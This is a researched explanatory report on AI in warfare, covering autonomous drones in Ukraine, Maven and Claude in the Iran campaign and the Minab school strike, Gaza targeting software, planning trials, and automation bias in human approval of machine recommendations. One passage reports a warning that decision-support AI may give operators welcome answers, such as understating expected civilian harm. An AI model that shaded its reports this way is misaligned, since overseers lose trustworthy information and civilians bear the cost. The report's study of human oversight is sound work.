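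In 2026 the technology spread to drones with a longer range. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that AI guided most of the strikes. The Hornet is an American-made drone that can fly more than 200 kilometres. A Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones put the Hornet's success rate above 80 per cent, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Independent counts are much smaller. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, cites analysts who assessed 130 strikes by drones of this range on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. Both figures can be right, because cameras and analysts miss many strikes, but outsiders can confirm only a small part of what the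 armed forces report.

All these success rates are for targets that a drone is already attacking, and finding a target is harder. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. A pilot in another unit told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw" and had trouble with vehicles moving over rough ground. Drones may be getting better at handling moving targets. In tests reported in September 2026, six of seven companies' drones detected and struck moving ground targets well enough for Ukraine's defence ministry to recommend buying them, according to OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026).

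Software can also be wrong about how sure it should be. The Air Force Times article mentions an experimental US Air Force targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021, while reporting 90 per cent confidence. If the strait drone made the same error, with the milder penalty of 20 points for hitting a civilian truck, it would calculate that firing was worth 7 points when it was actually worth minus 12.5. The drone would wrongly fire, even though its designers had set the scores correctly.

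### Drones that choose the target

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that Ukrainian investigators concluded from the wreckage that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, but it chose the exact point to attack by itself once it was close. That point was most likely the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone hit a wall before reaching its target.

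The evidence for this is fairly good, but most of it comes from one side in the war. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), the drones in this group carried cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. The investigators said they found terrain images on the drone's unencrypted computer, along with code showing which objects it could recognise. Reporters photographed the same kind of computer in two other Russian drones, and its maker, Nvidia, confirmed the model. So people still chose a petrol station in a city as the place to attack, but the drone now chose what to hit there.

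Ukraine may have gone further two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten drones flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. If his account is true, people chose only the area. But it depends on the manufacturer's word, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed.

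In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, described another weapon that chooses its own targets, with no radio link to a pilot. Ukraine had tested it in strikes in occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. The tests seem to conflict with Ukrainian rules, which forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Most self-guiding drones in the war still attack targets that a person has picked.

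### Learned policies in air combat

Air combat comes closest to Payne's picture of a machine with its own way of fighting. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held simulated dogfights between programs. The winner, which had been trained by reinforcement learning, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. It often attacked head-on with its gun, which US training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide. It also had its opponent's exact position, which no real pilot has.

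DARPA and the US Air Force then moved learned policies into a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. It first flew with them in December 2022, and in September 2023 it fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, closing to within about 600 metres. The policy chose how to turn, climb and position the aircraft. People set the safety limits, and two pilots sat on board ready to take over, though DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. The flights showed that a learned policy could fly a dogfight safely, but not that it would win, because neither side fired live weapons and DARPA did not publish a score.

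The Swedish manufacturer Saab tested a different division of labour in May and June 2025. A program called Centaur, built by the German company Helsing, flew a Gripen E fighter in three practice fights at long range, where pilots rely on radar and missiles. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled when to fire. The pilot formally made the decision to fire, but a pilot who hasn't flown the approach may find it hard to judge whether the program's advice is good.

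Two uncrewed American fighter prototypes, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. In November an uncrewed Turkish fighter, the Kızılelma, shot down a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile, and in December Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 did the same in Australia. Boeing said that an operator in a separate radar aircraft authorised the MQ-28's shot. As with the Gripen, the machine did much of the flying and a person decided whether to fire.

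Ukraine uses cheaper machines in real air combat. Its interceptor drones hunt Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), one interceptor automated 95 per cent of an engagement in the Kharkiv region, from launch to the destruction of the Shahed, but the operator still had to click once. A Shahed has no crew, so the case for removing that click is stronger than it would be for a drone attacking targets on a road, provided that no other aircraft are nearby.

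### Why armed forces delegate

Adams expected speed to push people out of the fight. That fits Phalanx and Patriot well, but it explains less about Ukraine, where a pilot usually has time to pick out a truck and jamming matters more. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest practical case for autonomy, because a drone that depends on a link is useless when the link fails. It also points out that nobody can recall a weapon that has gone wrong when communications are lost.

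Armies can sometimes overcome jamming without delegating decisions to machines. Some Ukrainian and Russian drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable that jammers can't block, so the pilot keeps control until impact. One Ukrainian pilot expected these drones to become more common. But the cable has to reach the target, which seems impractical for a Hornet flying 200 kilometres. Drones at that range also need another way to find their position when jamming disrupts satellite navigation. Ukraine's defence ministry says they compare the roads and rivers below with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

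The growing use of drones adds to the pressure to automate. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, told Reuters that flights by mid-range drones had increased 28-fold in a year (*Ukraine's drone commander wants to cut Crimea off from Russia*, 2026). His units make up 2.5 per cent of the armed forces but, by their own count, cause about a third of Russian losses. Brovdi wants to double their share. If each drone needs a skilled pilot from launch to impact, the supply of pilots limits the number of attacks. Software that takes over part of the flight raises that limit, and software that also finds the target could nearly remove it.

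Drone pilots are also in danger, because Russia has formed a unit, Rubicon, to find and attack them. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*, Fedorov gave this as a reason for more autonomy, but his nearer goal was to let pilots fly drones at the front from any city in Ukraine. That would protect pilots while still letting them choose the target, as long as the link to the drone held.

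### The moment of firing

A pilot watching live video can see that someone is giving up. In May 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender, and its operators spared him and guided him to their lines. A drone that has locked on to a soldier and lost its link to the pilot can't respond to a surrender unless its designers have taught it to recognise one and break off. *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukraine has more than five million annotated battlefield videos for training AI, some of which show people running or hiding as drones approach. Those scenes might make a pilot hesitate, but a program could also learn from them where people hide. Fedorov's aides said in the spring of 2026 that the technology mostly identified equipment, not soldiers.

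When a machine decides to fire, fear and exhaustion also no longer affect the decision, which prevents the kind of mistakes Heller's recruit made. Whether that saves lives depends on how often people at the controls hold back for a good reason compared with how often they fire for a bad one, and nobody seems to have counted either.

Fear and tiredness still affect the people who choose the settings. Patriot crews in 2003 had received warnings about chemical weapons, and the battalion's officer was rushing to respond to an apparent missile attack when he gave the order that brought down the F-18. A captain who has just seen another ship sink may turn the Aegis key sooner than one on a quiet patrol.

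Phalanx and Patriot follow rules that engineers wrote, and a drone locked onto a target mainly follows the target's shape. Only the learned policies in air combat choose their own tactics, so most of these machines are not the alien strategists that Payne describes. But even a simple machine can separate a human choice from its result. The people who sent the Molniya to Zaporizhzhia had chosen a petrol station in a city and trained the drone to look for propane tanks. The drone had no antenna, so none of them could see who was standing there when it arrived.

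## What happens when software picks targets and drafts plans for a campaign?

The people who sent the Molniya to Zaporizhzhia only had to pick one target, but a large air campaign involves thousands. A headquarters has to find them, decide which matter most and match each one with a weapon. Decision-support systems now do much of this work.

### How a target gets onto the list

The best-known of these systems is the American military's Maven Smart System, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone footage with image-recognition software. Palantir, an American software company, has since expanded it to combine radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data in one picture of the battlefield (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026).

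Suppose the general in the strait campaign had such a system. It first searches the incoming data for anything that might be a launcher. Image recognition marks truck-shaped objects, and a language model picks out mentions of launchers in intelligence reports. The system then has to match the findings that refer to the same object, a step called data fusion.

Fusion can make a target look more certain than it is by counting the same evidence twice. Say one truck in ten on the coast road is a launcher, so the odds that any given truck is a launcher are 1 to 9. A drone image that is five times likelier to come from a launcher than from an ordinary truck raises the odds to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36 per cent. A written report that is four times likelier if the truck is a launcher raises them to 20 to 9, or about 69 per cent. The second increase is correct only if the report is independent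 evidence. If its writer only looked at the same drone image, the report adds nothing and the probability is still about 36 per cent.

Buildings and other fixed targets usually come from a database. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the American armed forces, maintains one with thousands of potential enemy locations. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

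An officer can ask Maven for targets of one kind, such as radar stations, ranked by strategic importance. For each target, the system proposes a weapon, a direction of attack and the unit best placed to strike. After the strike, it processes the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems to do this.

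A ranking by importance doesn't show how likely each entry is to be correct. Pentagon figures from 2024, cited by the Air Force Times, showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. The software has probably improved since then, but better image recognition doesn't help with an old database entry if nobody runs the software on a new picture. If only one building in a thousand changed its use each year, about ten entries in every thousand would be wrong after ten years without updates.

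### The campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. The American version of Maven ran partly on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which had been part of the system since late 2024.

Accounts differ on how much Claude did. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them, and that pairing it with Claude turned battle planning from a weeks-long process into one commanders could carry out during the fighting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, in which Claude quickly scanned and summarised documents. These accounts are compatible if most of the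 1,000 targets were already on American lists and the software mainly retrieved and ranked them.

The pace is better documented. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. If both figures were counted the same way, American forces hit about 460 targets a day in the first twelve days and about 290 a day after that. Israel told the Washington Post that it had struck 3,400 targets by about 11 March.

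People had done much of the selection before the war. Israel's military said the two countries spent "thousands of hours" building target lists, and the Americans added hundreds of locations in the final weeks. In the American process, somebody nominates a target, military lawyers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. Albergotti reports that reviewers check planned targets again in the final 24 to 48 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot".

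A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If each takes half an hour to check, the checking takes 500 hours, or about 21 people working around the clock. Staff can do most of the checking on buildings before a war starts, so the time pressure should be worst for targets that appear during the fighting, such as missile trucks. But the worst known American error of the campaign involved a building that had stood for years.

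### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The building had once belonged to the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* recounts that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down and the school got its own entrances. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. All of this was visible in commercial satellite images, and the school had had an online presence for years.

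The missiles hit on the first morning of the war, while children were in the school. Just Security reports that there were three Tomahawk cruise missiles, which in this war only the United States is known to have used. It says the principal moved the pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion and phoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons aged seven and eight, gave the Washington Post a different order of events. He said the school had already called him to fetch them and he was waiting outside when the first missile hit. Two more blasts followed within about ten seconds. If the gap was instead several minutes, somebody might have had a chance to stop the later missiles.

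The death toll is also uncertain. Michigan Public (2026) and Just Security give at least 165. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths in March and later reported 182, consisting of 168 children and 14 adults. The Office of Senator Schiff (2026) put the total at roughly 175, only about 120 of them children. More than 120 days after the attack, the Associated Press (2026) found that there was still no final account of what had happened.

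The reported cause is an outdated entry in the target database. The DIA still listed the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command used that entry to produce coordinates for the missiles. One person told the Washington Post that the building was on the list as a factory.

In 2019 at least one analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

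Commanders did receive a more general warning. The software they used to develop targets contained alerts that some of the intelligence was years old and needed rechecking, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Commanders couldn't have learned from an alert about old intelligence that the building was a school, but it gave them a reason to look again, and a recent satellite image would have shown the playground.

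Most of this comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has kept its investigation secret. Within a week, the first two stages of the usual damage review had indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which the DIA normally examines all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike, but a US official said an independent investigation had replaced the third stage.

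Members of Congress say the officer leading that investigation submitted a first report in April. Cooper said on 19 May that the work was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July about two dozen senators demanded the complete report by the 20th. A Senate committee also voted to limit Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until he released it, as Amnesty International USA reported. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story. It had apparently not appeared by early December.

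### Did AI contribute to the mistake?

American officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they called "human error in wartime". Albergotti came to the same conclusion after speaking to former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The base was a fixed target, probably from a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and human analysts had missed the changes around the school. Albergotti thinks AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, since even an internet search would have turned up the school. A similar mistake happened in 1999, long before Maven existed, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had used an outdated map.

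Other writers think the software mattered even if it didn't create the error. Just Security argues that if Maven took in old database entries without checking them, it may have "laundered" the mistake by making it look like the result of fresh analysis. Klare writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, which contradicts Albergotti's account of where the target came from. Three people who know the vetting process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been checked again because the operation was so large and fast. Another said the number of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

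The evidence so far supports the officials' account of where the error came from. The entry was wrong years before anyone connected Claude to Maven, and no published evidence shows that the software ranked the school above other targets. But the critics have a good case that faster targeting weakened the checks. A headquarters that can process a thousand targets in a day is likely to ask for a thousand, and each one then gets less attention unless the number of analysts grows too.

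But the software didn't force anyone to hurry. The United States chose the day the war began, and buildings, unlike missile trucks, can't move. Commanders could have held back every target with an age warning until someone looked at a new image. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

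Similar software could also do some of that checking. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing the database with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. That wouldn't need a very advanced system. In Minab, the military had automated the ranking of targets before it connected the databases that held the correction.

### Target lists in Gaza

Israel had already used software to generate targets on a large scale in Gaza, where the software's own classifications seem to have been a much bigger source of error. In *"Lavender"*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a program that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said that the program, called Lavender, marked as many as 37,000 people. The army had found that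 it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, but some officers spent only about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Another program, the Gospel, proposed buildings to attack.

Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, that examination was often too quick to catch the program's mistakes. Experiments on people who approve machine recommendations suggest why this happens.

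### How software drafts a plan

The general in the strait needs more than a ranked list to decide which attack should come first and how many aircraft to keep in reserve. Planning software helps by generating and comparing courses of action. It starts from the commander's aim, the available forces and data about their weapons. It combines units, routes and timings in many ways, and discards any plan that breaks a fixed limit, such as one that leaves an aircraft without enough fuel to return. It then estimates what each remaining plan would achieve and what it would use up or lose, often by simulating it many times, and turns these estimates into a score.

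Suppose two plans survive. Plan A should destroy eight launchers and lose three aircraft, and plan B should destroy six launchers and lose one aircraft. If the loss of an aircraft cancels out *w* destroyed launchers, the scores are:

A: 8 − 3*w*

B: 6 − *w*

Plan A ranks first when *w* is below 1, and plan B when it is above 1. The ranking depends on whether an aircraft is worth more than a launcher, which simulation can't determine. Somebody has to choose *w*, and a general who sees only the final ranking may not know that someone made that choice.

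The US Air Force has run the most informative public trials of such software, a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first, held in Las Vegas in April 2025, software developers and military personnel spent two weeks building prototypes together. In the second, in August, the software recommended how to respond to battle problems. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the software made each recommendation in less than ten seconds and created 30 times more options than teams of people without it. The Department of War reported that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was about as accurate as people.

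The software produced about 300 solutions per problem, far more than a commander can read. In one case, the developers could have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent by adjusting a single algorithm. At 70 per cent, about 90 of the 300 would not have worked.

The third trial, in September 2025, tested whole courses of action. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that tools from six companies competed with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. Some problems were routine for the Air Force, such as planning an airstrike or redirecting aircraft whose base was damaged. Others were less familiar, such as protecting a disabled navy ship as it drifted. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and evaluators judged 48 per cent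 of these viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and 97 per cent of the best tool's courses of action met the same standard.

The comparison favours the software in several ways. It sets the best of six tools against the human participants as a whole, whom the Air Force had deliberately put under stress and outside their normal training. One of them was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot parts of them while the software retained everything. The company with the best tool had also adjusted the spreadsheets beforehand and converted the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a real campaign, somebody would have to do that every time the situation changed.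 Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

Even so, the speed advantage is too large to dismiss, and it creates a problem. If each human plan took 19 minutes, a person would produce about three in an hour, and one or two of them would be unworkable. The best tool, at one plan a minute, would produce 60, and about two would be unworkable. The number of unworkable plans is nearly the same, but an officer would have to find them among about 58 workable ones. Viable only means that a plan could work, so the evaluators' figures don't show whether the software's plans would have done better than the best human plan against a real enemy.

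The DASH problems had to fit into an hour, but the Pentagon also wants software for planning whole campaigns. In March 2025 its Defense Innovation Unit gave the company Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, which uses language models and simulations to help staffs draft plans and test them in wargames. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. In January 2026 the department announced a broader project, Agent Network, for AI agents that help with everything from campaign planning to the steps of a single attack. The department doesn't seem to have published results for either project comparable to the DASH figures, so claims about how well AI plans a campaign are still mostly predictions.

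### Smaller staffs and tighter control

This software speeds up the work that a commander's staff largely exists to do. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University, reported that about 20 people in an American army corps using Maven could do the kind of targeting work that had occupied more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller headquarters is easier to hide and move, which matters when drones can find and attack it.

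The drawback of a smaller staff is that it has fewer people who might notice a mistake. An officer who has spent a week working out a route knows where it is weakest, while one who receives the finished route in a minute has to trust it or start again. Shanahan said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. If software takes over the routine work through which junior officers learn, even fewer people may be able to tell when its output is wrong.

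Software could also change who decides. Mission command relies partly on subordinates knowing more than the general about their own part of the battlefield. With Maven, the general may see the same drone video as the lieutenant, along with much that the lieutenant can't, and can assign a unit to a target with a click. The general will be tempted to intervene, especially when a single mistake could kill civilians and cause a political crisis.

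Planning software could also give subordinates more say. A battalion with good software could prepare an operation that once needed a much larger headquarters, and could carry on with it if jamming cut its links to the general. The Minab case supports giving subordinates more say, because the combined picture at the top was wrong despite drawing on more data, and an analyst much lower down had known better since 2019.

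Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect software to end up directing people. Many military writers hope for "centaurs", teams in which a human mind guides a machine's strength, named after the mythical creature with a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke think teams will more often resemble the minotaur, which had a bull's head and a human body. Machines are improving faster at planning and calculation than at moving over rough ground or searching a house, so an army may fight best when AI does the thinking and soldiers do the physical work.

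Maven's proposals for which unit should attack which target are an early step in that direction, although an officer still gives the order. The arrangement would become a minotaur if officers passed on those proposals automatically. Soldiers would then receive tasks from a program that has no information about what they have just seen, but mission command depends on soldiers being able to depart from the plan.

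### Chinese work on AI commanders

China's armed forces have a weaker tradition of leaving decisions to subordinates, so they would lose less by centralising. They also doubt their officers, few of whom have fought in a war. Officials criticise the "five incapables", officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Software that helps with all five tasks has obvious appeal.

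Elsa Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, found Chinese military writers discussing a point at which combat would move too fast for human minds, so that people would have to leave much of the decision-making to machines. Their reasoning is close to Adams's, but they treated this change as something for China to prepare for and exploit. They also had to reckon with the Communist Party's insistence on controlling the military, which makes an independent machine commander hard to accept.

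Chinese researchers are already testing parts of the idea. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University had used the Chinese language model DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that the team said would take human planners 48 hours. This comparison doesn't show how good the assessments were.

*Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander in a PLA laboratory*, by Stephen Chen (2024) in the South China Morning Post, describes a program that takes the place of the supreme commander in large computer wargames at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University. Researchers need many simulated wars, and senior generals don't have time to take part in them all. The program makes decisions without human help, but only inside the laboratory.

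Its designers gave it human traits. By default it behaves like a calm, experienced strategist, and they can change its personality to resemble other kinds of general. They also limited its memory to imitate human forgetting, so it discards some of what it has learned when the memory is full. In the American trials, by contrast, remembering every page of the briefing was one of the software's main advantages. The Chinese designers needed a realistic substitute for a human general, but an army that wanted a machine to win its wars would probably remove the memory limit.

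## Does a person who approves a machine's recommendation still decide?

The program in the Chinese laboratory commands simulated forces without human approval, whereas in the campaign against Iran a commander had to approve each target. David Deptula, a retired American general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

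Human approval is meant to keep AI in a supporting role, but it can do so only if the person might have said no. If an officer would have approved any target the software listed, then the software chose the target and the officer only recorded that choice by signing.

### What real approval requires

Suppose software has marked a truck on a coast road as a launcher, and an officer at headquarters must approve or reject the strike. To make a real decision, she needs time to examine the target, some information that doesn't come from the software, a fair idea of when the software goes wrong, and the freedom to refuse.

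A person who checks the software's label by opening the same drone image will probably see what the label has led her to expect. A radio intercept or a call to a nearby patrol could prove the label wrong. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Finding such a source can be difficult because a report written by a person may rest on something a machine produced.

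The officer also needs to check what the software predicts about the strike. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that these systems may give operators welcome answers instead of accurate ones. For example, a system might understate the expected harm to civilians when an accurate estimate would hinder the mission. An officer who checks only that the truck is a launcher would miss that error.

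She needs to know how the software goes wrong, though not the mathematics inside it. For example, it might confuse launchers with timber lorries in heavy rain, or only 80 per cent of the objects it labels "94 per cent" might turn out to be launchers.

Her freedom to refuse depends partly on what happens to people who refuse. If she rejects a strike on a real launcher and it sinks a ship the next morning, she will be on record as having overruled a correct recommendation. If she approves a strike on what turns out to be a timber lorry, she will be on record as having followed the system, as everyone else does. A headquarters that requires written reasons only for refusals encourages her to approve.

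Pressure can remove several of these conditions at once. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander facing a targeting screen full of structures and heat signatures while the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. An AI highlights one building. The commander is still free to choose another building or none, but has no time to examine the others.

### How much time does each target get?

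Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers, who each work one twelve-hour shift a day, and 1,000 targets a day, roughly the number on the first day of the war with Iran. If nobody takes a break, the reviewers have 7,200 minutes in total, which is 7.2 minutes per target, or 3.6 minutes per check if every target gets two separate checks.

A second check doesn't always help if it halves the time for each review. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong, and a reviewer with the full 7.2 minutes catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. If two reviewers with half the time each catch 55 per cent of the mistakes they see, the first lets 45 through and the second lets through about 20 of those, roughly the same as with one check. If they each catch only 40 per cent, 36 wrong targets get through, which is worse than with one check. These figures assume that the second reviewer doesn't repeat the first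 one's mistakes, but the second reviewer is likely to repeat them if both look at the same image.

*Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions a European general who would like to identify 3,000 targets a day. At that rate, the ten reviewers would have 2.4 minutes for each target, or 72 seconds for each of two checks.

Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes a US Air Force goal of hitting 1,000 targets an hour, and calculates that this would leave less than four seconds for each strike decision. That is correct if one commander approves every strike in turn, but several reviewers could work at once. To give each target 7.2 minutes, the Air Force would need 120 reviewers at a time, or 240 people on twelve-hour shifts. It could provide that many people, but would lose some of the reduction in staff that makes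 the software attractive. A commander who gives final approval to every strike would still have less than four seconds for each.

War Room (2026), published by the US Army War College, expects decisions in battle to become faster and more complex, and systems that rely on people to perform worse as a result. More complex targets take longer to check, so the ten reviewers would get through fewer in a shift.

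### When people trust the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead someone to act on bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting a machine's advice even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are.

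In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues used simulated drone strikes to test trust in machine advice. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of aerial images, each with a symbol that marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their minds.

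The robot's answers were random, but when it disagreed with participants, they reversed their decisions well over half the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent on their first answers to about 50 per cent on their final ones.

The participants had some reason to listen to the robot, since they were relying on their memory of a brief glimpse. An officer with a clear video might be harder to sway. But the researchers had told the participants that the robot could be wrong, and this warning did not stop them from being swayed.

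How much people know about AI also seems to affect how much they rely on its advice. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers worse, by giving them confidence in the software before they know its faults. However, the study compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course.

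In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to the level it warranted. The researchers think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but say they can't prove it.

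There are other possible explanations. The cadets were at an American academy, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test in May 2025, after the public survey was published, so they had had longer to get used to AI. And they were volunteers; fewer than half of the 529 whom the course director invited took part.

The cadets typically finished the survey in 12 minutes and were in no danger. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites research showing that automation bias grows under the kind of pressure and stress typical of war. The West Point result is encouraging about training, but it is weak evidence of how a serving officer would behave in the tenth hour of a shift. Kahn and colleagues note that there is little research on how military personnel behave with such systems. Some earlier surveys found that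 military respondents trusted AI in theory and took a conservative view of how armed forces should use it, but those surveys measured opinions, which may not predict how people use the systems in practice.

Better software can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose each of the ten reviewers checks 100 targets a day. If one target in ten is wrong, a reviewer sees ten mistakes a day and has good reason to stay alert. If one in a thousand is wrong, a reviewer sees a mistake about once every ten days.

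The more accurate software is still much safer. It makes one mistake in 1,000 targets, and even if the reviewer misses it, that is fewer than the 20 that get past alert reviewers when the software makes 100. The danger comes when conditions change. If the enemy starts disguising launchers as timber lorries and the software begins to mark real lorries as targets, reviewers who have seen almost no mistakes for months may be slow to notice.

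### The Vincennes ignored data that were right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew thought an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them. The airliner was climbing, and the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its altitude correctly, along with a civilian identification signal.

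Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim. The system's data were correct, but people had to interpret them, and they labelled the aircraft hostile. The investigators thought stress and expectation had probably distorted what the crew saw. Once they believed a fighter was attacking, some reported that it was descending when its recorded altitude was rising.

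The design of the system made this mistake easier. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller screen and compare the readings over time. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but the captain didn't change his mind. He had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, about as long as a reviewer gets for each check when every target is checked twice.

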